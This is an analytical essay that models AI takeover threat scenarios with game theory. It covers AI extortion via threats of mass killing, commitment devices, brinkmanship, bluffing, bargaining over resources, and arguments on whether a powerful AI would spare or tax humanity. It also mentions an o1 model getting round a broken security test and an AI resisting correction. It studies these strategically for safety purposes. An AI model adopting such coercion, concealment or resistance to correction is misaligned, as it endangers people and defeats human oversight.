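In his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman described a standoff in which people discover that an AI is misbehaving and consider destroying the server farms it runs on. The AI then demonstrates that it could kill most of the people in their country and every other country. Shulman thought this might well make a government hesitate.

The AI in his example demands only that people leave it alone while it builds robots and factories that can survive without human help. If people agree, they can still destroy the server farms, but that threat will no longer matter once the robots and factories can sustain themselves.

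Patel objected that giving in would only delay defeat. If the AI's real aim is to take over, a government might do better to lose most of its population than to lose control completely. Shulman answered that people would be choosing between certain death now and a chance of something better. They might catch up with the AI, or it might keep a promise to treat them well, though they would find it hard to tell in advance whether it would. He thought the threat alone would not let the AI take over the world, but could deter many countermeasures.

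Shulman's answer assumes that the AI would attack if people refused. That assumption is doubtful if the attack would also destroy the AI's own supply of power and repairs.

### Would the AI carry out its threat?

A simple game shows how the two cases differ. The AI first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, people either give in or refuse. If they refuse, the AI either backs down or attacks. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each side.

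| Outcome | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes no demand | 40 | 60 |
| People give in | 70 | 30 |
| People refuse and the AI backs down | 35 | 60 |
| The AI attacks and loses its supply | 0 | 0 |
| The AI attacks and survives | 50 | 0 |

An AI that backs down ends up with 35 instead of 40 because people now know that it threatened them and take precautions.

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision. After a refusal, an AI that depends on people gets 35 for backing down and nothing for attacking, so it backs down. People can predict this, so the AI's threat isn't credible, however destructive its weapon is. They refuse, because refusing leaves them with 60 rather than the 30 they would get by giving in. The AI can predict the refusal, so it makes no demand and keeps its 40.

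An AI that can survive the attack gets 50 for attacking and 35 for backing down, so it will attack if people refuse. Refusing would leave people with nothing, so they accept 30 and the AI gets 70. Patel's objection doesn't change their choice, because even if giving in only delays their defeat and is worth just 5 to them, that is still better than nothing.

Most real cases would fall between the two. If the AI has probability *q* of surviving, attacking is worth 50*q* on average. This is more than 35 when *q* is above 0.7, so an AI that is 60 percent sure of surviving backs down and one that is 80 percent sure attacks. A small improvement in its robots or spare parts could therefore lead it to attack instead of backing down. Above 80 percent, the AI would prefer attacking even to leaving things as they are, which gives it a reason to strike without making any demand.

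The game assumes that the AI can only attack fully or not at all, that it decides freely at the end, and that everyone knows *q*. Each of these assumptions favors one side or the other.

### Smaller demands and smaller attacks

An AI that needs the power grid could still threaten an attack that leaves the grid running. Suppose this attack would cost people 15 units and leave the AI with 37, slightly more than if it backed down, because it would keep its reputation for carrying out threats. The threat is now believable, but it is too weak to win the whole demand, because people would rather suffer the attack and keep 45 units than give in and keep 30.

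The AI can instead ask for 10 units at a time. People give in to the first demand because 50 is better than 45. They face the same choice at the second demand, between 40 and 35, and again at the third. They end up with 30, an outcome they would have refused if the AI had made a single large demand.

People who expected all three demands would do better to refuse the first, as long as the AI stopped after one attack. A second attack would leave them with 30 anyway. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites more of them. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists this among several explanations for why compellence seems harder than deterrence.

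Limited cut-offs work well against limited attacks. If people respond to each attack by disconnecting a site worth 5 units to the AI, attacking leaves it with 32 units instead of 37. The AI then does better by backing down, so its threat is once again not credible.

### Giving up the choice

The dependent AI's difficulty is that it can reconsider after people refuse. It could try to give up that choice by building a mechanism that attacks automatically if they refuse. If people believe that nobody can stop the mechanism, they have to choose between 30 and nothing, so they give in, even though an attack would also destroy the AI.

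Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other has to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the closest real example, a Soviet system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to make the final decision.

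Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Respondents took explicit nuclear threats more seriously than vague ones. All three groups gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats a human would carry out, but the results were inconsistent. Survey answers about an imaginary war are also weak evidence of what a government would do with millions of lives at stake.

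An AI might also find it harder than a government to convince people that it had given up control. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a computer makes a nuclear threat believable because, unless someone programs it to, it doesn't take into account how much harm the war would do. An AI that plans ahead and wants to keep its data centers would consider that harm. Like a political leader, it would have to hand the decision to a simpler system to make its threat believable. People would then wonder whether it had kept a way to cancel the attack, and they would have trouble checking.

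Shulman described a version that people could check, in which an AI begins a slow-killing attack and protects only those who surrender. People would see the deaths approaching, and the AI would not need to decide again to harm them. For a dependent AI this is a desperate gamble, because its own supply would be failing at the same time. In the example, an AI that commits to an attack it cannot survive gets 70 if people give in and nothing if they don't. It should do this only if it is more than 57 percent sure they will give in.

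The worst case is that both sides commit at about the same time. If people have publicly promised never to give in, and the AI activates its mechanism before learning of that promise, neither side can back down.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling explained how a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Strategists call the general method brinkmanship.

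Suppose refusing the AI's demand leads to disaster with probability *r*, and otherwise the AI backs down. Refusing is then worth 60(1 − *r*) on average and giving in is worth 30, so people should give in once *r* is above one half.

Patel's objection matters much more here than it did when the attack was certain. If people think giving in is worth only 12 units, because the AI will take the rest later, they should hold out until the risk passes 80 percent. A believable assurance that it won't take the rest is therefore especially valuable to an AI that relies on brinkmanship.

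A disaster would also ruin an AI that depends on people. Suppose such an AI thinks that people will soon give in unless disaster comes first. Holding out is then worth 70(1 − *r*) to it, where *r* is the risk of disaster, and backing down is worth 35. With these numbers, it will run a risk of up to one half, the same as people will, so neither side has an advantage.

If an AI is partly independent of people, the two sides are no longer evenly matched. An AI with a 50 percent chance of surviving the disaster would get 25 units from it on average, and would hold out until the risk of disaster reached about 78 percent. The same AI could not credibly threaten a deliberate attack, because that would require a 70 percent chance of survival. Brinkmanship could therefore give an AI an advantage over people long before it can manage without them.

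Political leaders seem to dislike this kind of gamble. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) compared how often nuclear and non-nuclear states made a show of force, such as moving troops, after issuing a demand. Nuclear states did so about 78 percent of the time and other states about 74 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann think leaders avoid nuclear brinkmanship because they would rather stay in control. An AI might not share this preference, but one that plans carefully could dislike relying on luck as much as a president does. Nobody has evidence from a comparable situation.

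### How fast each side can decide

An AI could make a demand and commit to it within minutes, while a government might need hours to assemble its decision-makers. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel has the advantage, so this speed seems to favor the AI.

But an AI that wants a concession has to wait for someone to grant it. Suppose it sets a short deadline, with an automatic attack if people miss it. People are willing to give in but may not agree in time. If the chance that they miss the deadline is above 43 percent, a dependent AI does better to make no demand. Requiring several governments to approve any deal would therefore make short deadlines more dangerous for the AI, provided the AI knew about the requirement.

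Speed is more dangerous when both sides automate their responses. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems erased about a trillion dollars in US stock market value within minutes, before prices recovered. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this kind of failure with a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. If a data center automatically cut its own power after a suspected attack, and an AI automatically retaliated for the loss, nobody would have time to question the alarm as Petrov did.

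### What people don't know about the AI

People would probably be unsure whether the AI could survive an attack, and a dependent AI would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its ability to do so. In the example, the AI loses only 5 units if a bluff fails and gains 30 if it succeeds, so it comes out ahead on average if people give in more than one time in seven.

Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the AI can survive on its own. In equilibrium, a dependent AI, meaning one that can't survive without people, bluffs a quarter of the time. Half of all threats are then real, and people give in to one threat in seven. If dependent AIs never bluffed, people would always give in, so a dependent AI would gain by bluffing. If dependent AIs always bluffed, only a fifth of threats would be real, and people would always refuse.

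A self-sufficient AI always makes the threat. People refuse it six times out of seven, and when they do, the AI attacks. The overall chance of an attack is about 17 percent, compared with zero when everyone knew what the AI could survive. Both sides would have preferred that people surrender, and the attack happens only because people could not tell a real threat from a bluff.

A self-sufficient AI could reduce the danger by proving its independence, for example by running a data center for months without human help, which a dependent AI could not do. History offers some evidence that demonstrations in general make threats more effective. Among the 210 threats between states that Sechser studied, half of those accompanied by a show of force succeeded, compared with 12.5 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and governments may be more likely to move troops when they already intend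 to fight.

People could also try to discourage bluffing by punishing it. If they shut down most of the operations of any AI that backed down, leaving it with 10 units instead of 35, a dependent AI would bluff only if it expected to succeed more than half the time. But the AI would also have less reason to back down, so it would attack if its chance of surviving were above 20 percent, rather than 70 percent. Heavy punishment is therefore a good policy only against an AI that almost certainly cannot survive alone. Against any other AI, people would do better to take precautions that leave it with something to lose.

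### Is the human threat any more believable?

The threat to cut an AI's power has to pass the same test. Suppose the AI has won its demand and now has 70 units, while people have 30. People threaten to disconnect it unless it gives back what it took. If disconnecting it works, people end up with 50, because they regain control but suffer from the outage. If the AI can still attack, they end up with nothing.

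People should carry out this threat only if the chance of an attack is below 40 percent, or below about 14 percent if carrying it out takes a much broader shutdown that leaves them only 35 units. A dependent AI will give way if it believes the threat, since it prefers 40 units to nothing.

A threat to cut the power in response to a mass-casualty attack is easier to believe, because people would have almost nothing left to protect. The AI would mainly doubt whether anyone could still reach the switches. The threat is less believable for a limited attack. An attack that takes 15 units from people leaves them with 45, and a full cut-off would reduce this to 35, so the AI can expect them not to order one.

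People can leave something to chance too. If any of several officials can order a cut-off, the AI can never be sure that all of them will hold back. In the example, an AI that has taken 70 units should return to its original 40 once the risk of a cut-off passes 43 percent. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan set a Cold War precedent by delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Disconnecting a data center by mistake does far less harm than launching a missile by mistake, so people can accept more of this risk, as long as the AI would not treat the mistake as an attack.

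Keeping the switches' locations secret makes them harder for an AI to disable, but they won't deter it unless it knows they exist. Governments might therefore announce that they have several independent ways to cut its power, demonstrate one, and hide the rest.

Shulman was lukewarm about the server farms as leverage. He told Patel that large sites are easy to identify and relatively vulnerable, which would constrain an AI that revealed its hostility early. He therefore expected an early takeover attempt to begin in secret if possible. An AI that can hide its intentions does not have to test whether people would carry out their threat.

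### How often do compellent threats work?

Political scientists have counted how often states succeed with demands of this kind. Sechser compiled 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann analyzed the same threats but counted a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By that stricter standard, slightly more than 30 percent succeeded.

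More powerful states did not do better. The two studies used different definitions of success, but the pattern is the same in both.

| Who made the threat | Sechser | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Any state with nuclear weapons | – | 20% |
| Any state without them | – | 32% |
| A nuclear state against a target without nuclear weapons | 18% | 16% |
| All other cases | 46% | 33% |

When Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other differences between the cases, nuclear and non-nuclear states had statistically indistinguishable success rates, so these raw figures don't show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. But the weapons did not bring easy victories. The United States could not force North Korea to return the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release its embassy hostages in 1979, although neither country had nuclear weapons and either could have complied without much harm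 to its security.

Sechser suggests that a powerful challenger gives its target more reason to stand firm, because the target's reputation is at stake. Patel's reply to Shulman follows a similar logic. People who expect a stronger opponent to come back with more demands have less to gain by meeting the current one.

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three main reasons why nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence, and some may not apply to an AI. The first is that nuclear weapons are bad for seizing things, since they may destroy the city or territory in dispute. An AI that wants working chip factories has the same problem if it threatens to kill the people who run them. The second is that a state that used nuclear weapons to win a dispute would face sanctions and isolation, but these might not bother an AI that already expected people to oppose it. The third is that states rarely make demands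 when their own survival is at stake, whereas an AI facing shutdown might believe that its survival is. An AI's threat could therefore be more credible than the nuclear record suggests.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has a more favorable view of nuclear threats. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He argues that this is because the stronger state would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one. A partly independent AI has the same advantage in the brinkmanship example.

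His critics question whether these crises involved threats. Kroenig drew on a well-known database of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an analysis in which about 85 percent of the database's cases contained no coercive threat. The database recorded the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union.

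Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, think both camps have counted the wrong things, because most threats by nuclear states are not nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. Three succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. With so few cases, judging one differently would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

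*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that nuclear threats have mixed results because, in most crises, a state that fears one can give way before anyone makes it. The states that hold out are the most determined, so the size of an arsenal no longer predicts who will win. But a threat can surprise a target that had no chance to back out, as happened with Japan. The paper argues that the balance of weapons should then affect the outcome, because the target had not already taken it into account.

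Shulman's standoff would probably be a surprise of this kind. The government built or permitted the server farms without expecting an ultimatum, so it hasn't shown it is willing to resist one. That is a reason to expect people to give in more often than the historical average.

Suppose a dependent AI expects people to give in 20 to 40 percent of the time, roughly as often as states have. In the earlier example, this is too low for an automatic threat, which needs a 57 percent chance of success, but more than enough for a bluff, which needs 14 percent. Even at this historical rate, people might therefore face many threats that AIs would never carry out.

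### Chips and rare earths

In the past few years, the United States and China have each withheld something the other needs. The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and semiconductor manufacturing, and refines more than 90 percent of them. In April 2025, it began requiring export licenses for several of them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

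China announced much wider controls that October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it paused them for a year as part of a trade truce, in which the United States agreed to lower tariffs and both sides suspended some export controls. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China has since extended the pause by two months, to January 10, 2027.

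The pause covers only part of the controls. Exporters still need a license for each sale of the seven elements restricted in April 2025, including two critical for high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level, and quotes a former Chinese official as saying that China has learned to keep its promises step by step. Moving in steps gives China something to withhold if the United States becomes tougher.

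The United States did become tougher. On November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule began requiring licenses for data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. China criticized the rule and has vowed to retaliate against such curbs. But news came five days later that China had also extended its suspension of some restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States, this time to January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

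So far, neither country has forced the other to give way. Each has kept its most important controls, and the truce continues through short extensions. This is roughly what one would expect when both sides can do serious damage gradually. Licenses allow gradual pressure because officials can approve more or fewer of them without announcing an ultimatum that they would later have to enforce or abandon.

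People bargaining with an AI could copy this method by restoring its power or chip supplies in stages, in return for concessions they can check. Copying the two governments' patience would be harder. A shortage of magnets takes weeks or months to close a factory, which leaves time for a summit, and neither government expects the other's export controls to destroy it. If an AI could kill millions of people within days, a slow exchange of small penalties would be much harder.

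## How good a settlement can dependence secure?

People could avoid a catastrophe and still get a bad deal. In the earlier game, people who gave in to the AI kept 30 of the 60 units they started with, even though the AI never attacked. A peaceful settlement only has to give each side more than it would get if bargaining failed. If the AI can make failure bad enough, people may accept terms that leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

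*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* compares these settlements with the world before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be apart. The paper's model shows when an AI's dependence on people is enough to secure mutualism.

### The share people need

Suppose people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. How well off people are depends on how much they have and how productively they can use it. The model sets their payoff at

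1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the first resources people get matter much more to them than the last.

Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and their productivity was 1, which gives a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI then raises s, for instance by inventing better medicines and crops, so people can reach the same payoff with less. The share that restores the baseline, x_h, satisfies

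1 − e^(−s·x_h) = 1 − e^(−1).

The two sides are equal when s·x_h = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, or half if it doubles productivity.

### What the AI would agree to

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its normal productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI with θ = 0.7 would produce 70 percent as much from the same resources if everyone stopped working for it. To get human help, it has to leave people at least a share x̄, enough to sustain their labor, institutions and infrastructure.

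Let κ be the AI's output when it has all the resources and human help. If it leaves people a share x ≥ x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works without human help, it produces κθ. An AI that does not care about people will therefore agree to x only if x < 1 − θ. The κ cancels out, so making the AI more capable does not change this limit unless it also makes the AI more independent.

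People may also be able to damage the AI if bargaining fails. The model expresses this damage as γ, a fraction of κ, so a failed bargain leaves the AI with κ(θ − γ). It will now agree to any x below 1 − θ + γ. People need more than x_h to be better off than before AI, so a deal that achieves this is possible only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The condition adds the two kinds of leverage described earlier. The AI loses 1 − θ when people stop supplying it, and people can destroy a further γ. The model assumes that γ is no larger than θ, since people can destroy only output that the AI would still have without them.

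The condition is also sufficient if x̄ is below 1 − θ + γ. Otherwise, sustaining people's work may take more from the AI than the work adds. Suppose s = 20, so people need 0.05 of the resources (x_h), but sustaining their work takes 0.1 (x̄). An AI with θ = 0.92 that faces no threat from people (γ = 0) meets the necessary condition, because 0.05 is less than 0.08. But sustaining their work would leave it with 0.9 of the full output, and it can produce 0.92 alone. Once the AI is fully independent, x̄ no longer matters, and people can do better than the baseline only if γ is greater than x_h.

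### A worked example

If s = 5 and x̄ = 0.1, people need a share of 0.2 to restore the baseline. Sustaining their work requires a smaller share, so x_h sets the limit.

| AI's independence θ | Limit on the human share without any threat of damage | Human payoff at that limit | Damage γ needed for terms above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | More than 0 |
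| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | More than 0.1 |
| 1 | No deal | – | More than 0.2 |

Exchange alone can be enough until the AI is 80 percent independent. After that, people must also be able to damage the AI, and once it is fully independent, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. Mohseni does not count such an arrangement as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

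The ability to destroy a fixed amount of output becomes less useful as the AI's output grows. Suppose people can destroy 20 units. Then γ is 0.4 if the AI can produce 50 units, 0.2 if it can produce 100, and 0.02 if it can produce 1,000. Growth like this could happen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. If the AI's output grew at the slower of these rates, γ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 in less than nine months, and at the faster rate in about five and a half.

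These rates describe the whole industry's hardware, and one AI's output could grow much more slowly. The damage people can do may also grow. A government with enough missiles for 20 data centers loses leverage as the AI spreads to 200. But if the law requires a working off switch in every new data center, people may always be able to turn off the same proportion of the AI's computing, and γ need not fall.

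### Who gets the gains?

An AI that would accept a human share of 0.5 may not have to offer that much. The model predicts the actual terms with the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Before multiplying, the model raises the AI's gain to the power p and the human gain to the power 1 − p, so a higher p moves the split in the AI's favor. Here p is the AI's bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

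People's disagreement point, the payoff they get if bargaining fails, depends on δ, the fraction of their pre-AI payoff they would lose. With δ = 0.5, their payoff would fall from 0.63 to about 0.32. The table gives the model's results for the same example, with no threat of damage to the AI.

| AI's bargaining power p | Human share if the AI depends on people completely | Human payoff | Independence at which people fall below the baseline |
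|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Close to 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | Already below it |

With overwhelming bargaining power, the AI offers as little as it can. People would accept anything worth more than 0.32, but the AI also has to leave them the 0.1 that keeps them working, which is worth 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39. They end up far below the baseline even though the AI can produce nothing without them, because they can keep working while being much poorer than before.

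The AI would have to offer more if people had less to lose from a breakdown. If δ were 0.2, they would hold out for a payoff of about 0.51, which would require 14 percent of the resources. But moderate protection from those losses may not help. Reducing δ from 0.8 to 0.5 changes nothing in this case, because people would still accept less than the AI must give them to keep them working. Their terms start to improve only when δ falls below about 0.38.

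Automation could make the terms worse for people even before the AI becomes independent. If the AI needed far fewer workers, it might be able to keep them supplied with a share of only 0.02, which would give people a payoff of about 0.10. People would refuse this because they could get 0.32 without a deal, so the AI would have to match that. This is less than the 0.39 they got when the AI needed more workers.

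An AI's bargaining power is hard to estimate, because the model takes p as given and nobody has measured it for a conflict like this. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a fully dependent AI was no more willing than people to risk disaster. This suggests that p need not be close to 1, although being able to commit first would raise p.

Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A deal that would leave both sides better off existed in 62.3 percent of them, but the predicted deal would do so in only 36.8 percent if the AI did not care about people at all. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities.

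In another of Mohseni's examples, with s = 3, an AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. People fall below the baseline when the AI is about 34 percent independent, although deals that would benefit both sides remain possible until it is 67 percent independent. Tracking whether AI still needs people could therefore be falsely reassuring, since the terms people get might become unacceptable while the AI still depends on them for most of its output.

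### Does the AI always want more?

In the model, the AI always gains from having more resources, so if it is fully independent and has nothing to fear, it will refuse to leave people even a tiny share. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this conclusion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

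Yudkowsky expects AI companies to produce systems that want a great deal. If an AI were content with one solar panel in the woods, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another. Training on harder problems also rewards persistence. When OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer security test in 2024, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another way into the test system, started the program itself and got the answer. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a hundred goals could want unlimited energy if just one of them always benefited from a little more.

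The o1 case is better evidence of persistence than of unlimited wants, because the model was working on a task with a definite end. If an AI were fully satisfied with 60 percent of the resources, it would lose nothing by leaving the other 40 percent to people, who with s = 5 would need only 20 percent to restore the baseline. But a limit on one goal may not be enough to make the AI leave the rest if it has other uses for it.

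An AI with diminishing returns from resources, unlike one whose wants have a limit, would always prefer to have more, so if it were fully independent, it would still refuse to share unless people could threaten it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) nevertheless proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns. Such an AI would be easier to deter, like the cautious one described earlier, and people might also be able to pay it not to rebel. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying some of an AI's wants when this is easy, as a backup to preventing unintended wants.

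How much an AI wants also affects how much it would have to care about people once their leverage is gone. Let α be the weight it puts on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own output. For a fully independent AI with overwhelming bargaining power, people get more than the baseline only if

α > κ / (κ + s/e).

With s = 5, the required weight is about 0.84 when κ is 10, 0.98 when κ is 100, and 0.998 when κ is 1,000. A more capable AI produces more with each unit of resources, so it must care more about people to give one up. If human productivity grew as fast as κ, the required weight would stay constant, at about 0.73 when s equals κ. The exact numbers depend on the units used for the two payoffs, but an AI with unlimited wants must care much more about people to leave them well off than an AI with limited wants.

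### One AI and one humanity

The model also treats people and AI as two unified parties. When human suppliers compete with each other, they get worse terms, as the two host countries did in the earlier example.

Competition among AIs would help people, but only to a point. If several AIs need human help and people can work with only one, each can bid a little more than its rivals. The bidding stops at a human share of 1 − θ, where the winner does no better than an AI that lost. In the example, AIs that are 60 percent independent could bid the human share up to 0.4, which gives people a payoff of about 0.86. A single AI with overwhelming power would offer only enough for a payoff of 0.39. But AIs that are 90 percent independent would bid no more than 0.1, so even fierce competition would leave people with a payoff of 0.39.

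The AIs also might not compete. Copies of one model, or several models run by one company, might bargain as a single party. Steven Byrnes argues that capable, selfish AIs could all gain by agreeing to take what people have, and that they would probably coordinate to do so. If they did, having many AIs would offer people little protection.

### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

An AI that no longer needs people might also have less reason to harm them. Barnett (2024) defended this view in the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, his proposal to give AIs legal rights such as the right to own property. He argued that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful, because they can no longer get in the way. For example, hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed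 with them might have a reason to fight.

Barnett considered the objection that AIs might treat people the way people treat wild animals, which often die because someone clears their forest. He gave several reasons to expect better treatment. People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements. AIs might protect less capable beings because a newer AI could one day outclass each of them. People might also use technology to enhance their abilities, which would help them remain part of an economy run by AIs.

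In the model, an AI that leaves people alone has a δ of zero. People would get no share of what it produces but would keep their baseline of 0.63. Mohseni accepts that this could happen, and that people lose from a breakdown only if the AI wants something they have. But an AI could take what it wants without violence by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

Barnett's argument is therefore stronger against attacks motivated by fear than against a contest for resources. Hunter-gatherers who threaten nobody may still live on valuable land. Yudkowsky gives the example that Europeans who arrived in the Americas did not necessarily gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

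Barnett also thought that even extortion by AIs would not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. He expected AIs to create so much wealth that people could still retire comfortably, though he acknowledged he had not fully defended this. Byrnes had given the example of an AI that offers not to release a pandemic in return for money, but soon demands far more. The deals would get worse for people as they had less to offer and the AIs stood to lose less by fighting.

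The model may underestimate what people would keep after a breakdown. It assumes that they end up no better off than before AI, but they might keep medicines and machines that AI had already invented. If those inventions still made their resources five times as productive, people could lose up to 80 percent of the resources and be no worse off than before AI. This makes Barnett's comfortable retirement more plausible, as long as the AI stops taking resources at that point, but an AI that can always use more has no reason to stop.

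People may also want more than a comfortable retirement. Mohseni agrees that an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption, since satisfying them would take few resources. But if they also value being able to correct the AI, it has a reason to resist, because a correction could stop it from achieving its goal. The more effective the corrections are, the more the AI has to care about people to accept correction. Retired people might be rich and still have no say over the system that supports them.

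### When would a much stronger AI hold back?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks when an AI far stronger than people, and indifferent to their welfare, would still choose not to take everything. He starts with a government that can punish theft. If punishing the AI leaves people better off than letting it steal, the threat is credible and the AI trades instead. He then assumes the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can move part of their production to another AI's territory, so the local AI may take less to persuade them to stay.

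If one AI dominates and people cannot leave, Thompson thinks it might tax them. Suppose that seizing everything gives it S this year but only s in each later year, because people no longer have much reason to produce. Taxing gives it T every year. If a gain next year is worth a fraction D of the same gain today, the AI prefers taxation when

D(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI taxes people as long as D is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a powerful AI to meet this kind of condition easily, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more predatory.

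This restraint does not make the settlement good. A tax that leaves people just enough reason to produce resembles the payment that keeps them working at 0.39. Thompson applies the same logic to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased the slaves' output. Many people would consider that a catastrophe, even though it avoids extinction and needless cruelty.

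Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people, so it has no interest in what they produce later. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing, and an AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. He adapts this from a study of how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI would pay only if the delayed trade were worth more to it than ignoring people. If the trade is worth 50 and ignoring them is worth 40, it must value the later gain at 80 percent or more of an immediate one. An AI that can do more for itself will find ignoring people more attractive, and if it ignores them, they will be left at subsistence.

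Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient. But his argument for taxation also assumes that the AI gets less when people stop producing. Suppose it seizes their land and uses robots to produce 70 units a year there. It gets 100 in the first year and 70 in each later year, compared with 60 every year from taxation. The AI's patience would not protect people in that case, however patient it is, because it gets more every year by seizing the land.

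Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better at every task, it might leave simple work to people and spend its own time on something harder. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the workers will continue to exist. A horse can still do useful work, but the work may not be worth the hay it eats. Mohseni points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Comparative advantage protects people only if their work adds more to the AI's output than the share of resources they need, so 1 − θ has to be greater than x_h.

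Thompson also briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might cause harm as a side effect, such as pollution, and that people might be able to pay it to stop. But if the AI has no use for anything people own, they probably have nothing to pay it with. They could offer not to damage it, but that offer would be worth only as much as the damage they could do.

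## Would a settlement last as the AI grows less dependent?

An AI that needs people today may agree to terms it would refuse a few years later. If it gains its own robots and power plants, people may have no way to hold it to the deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. People who see this coming may turn down an agreement that would have suited both sides.

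### Why countries fight when both could do better

War destroys things, so two sides who agree on their chances should be able to find a division they both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are disputing 100 units, a war would destroy 20, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 from a war, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have an incentive to mislead. Or the two sides may face a commitment problem.

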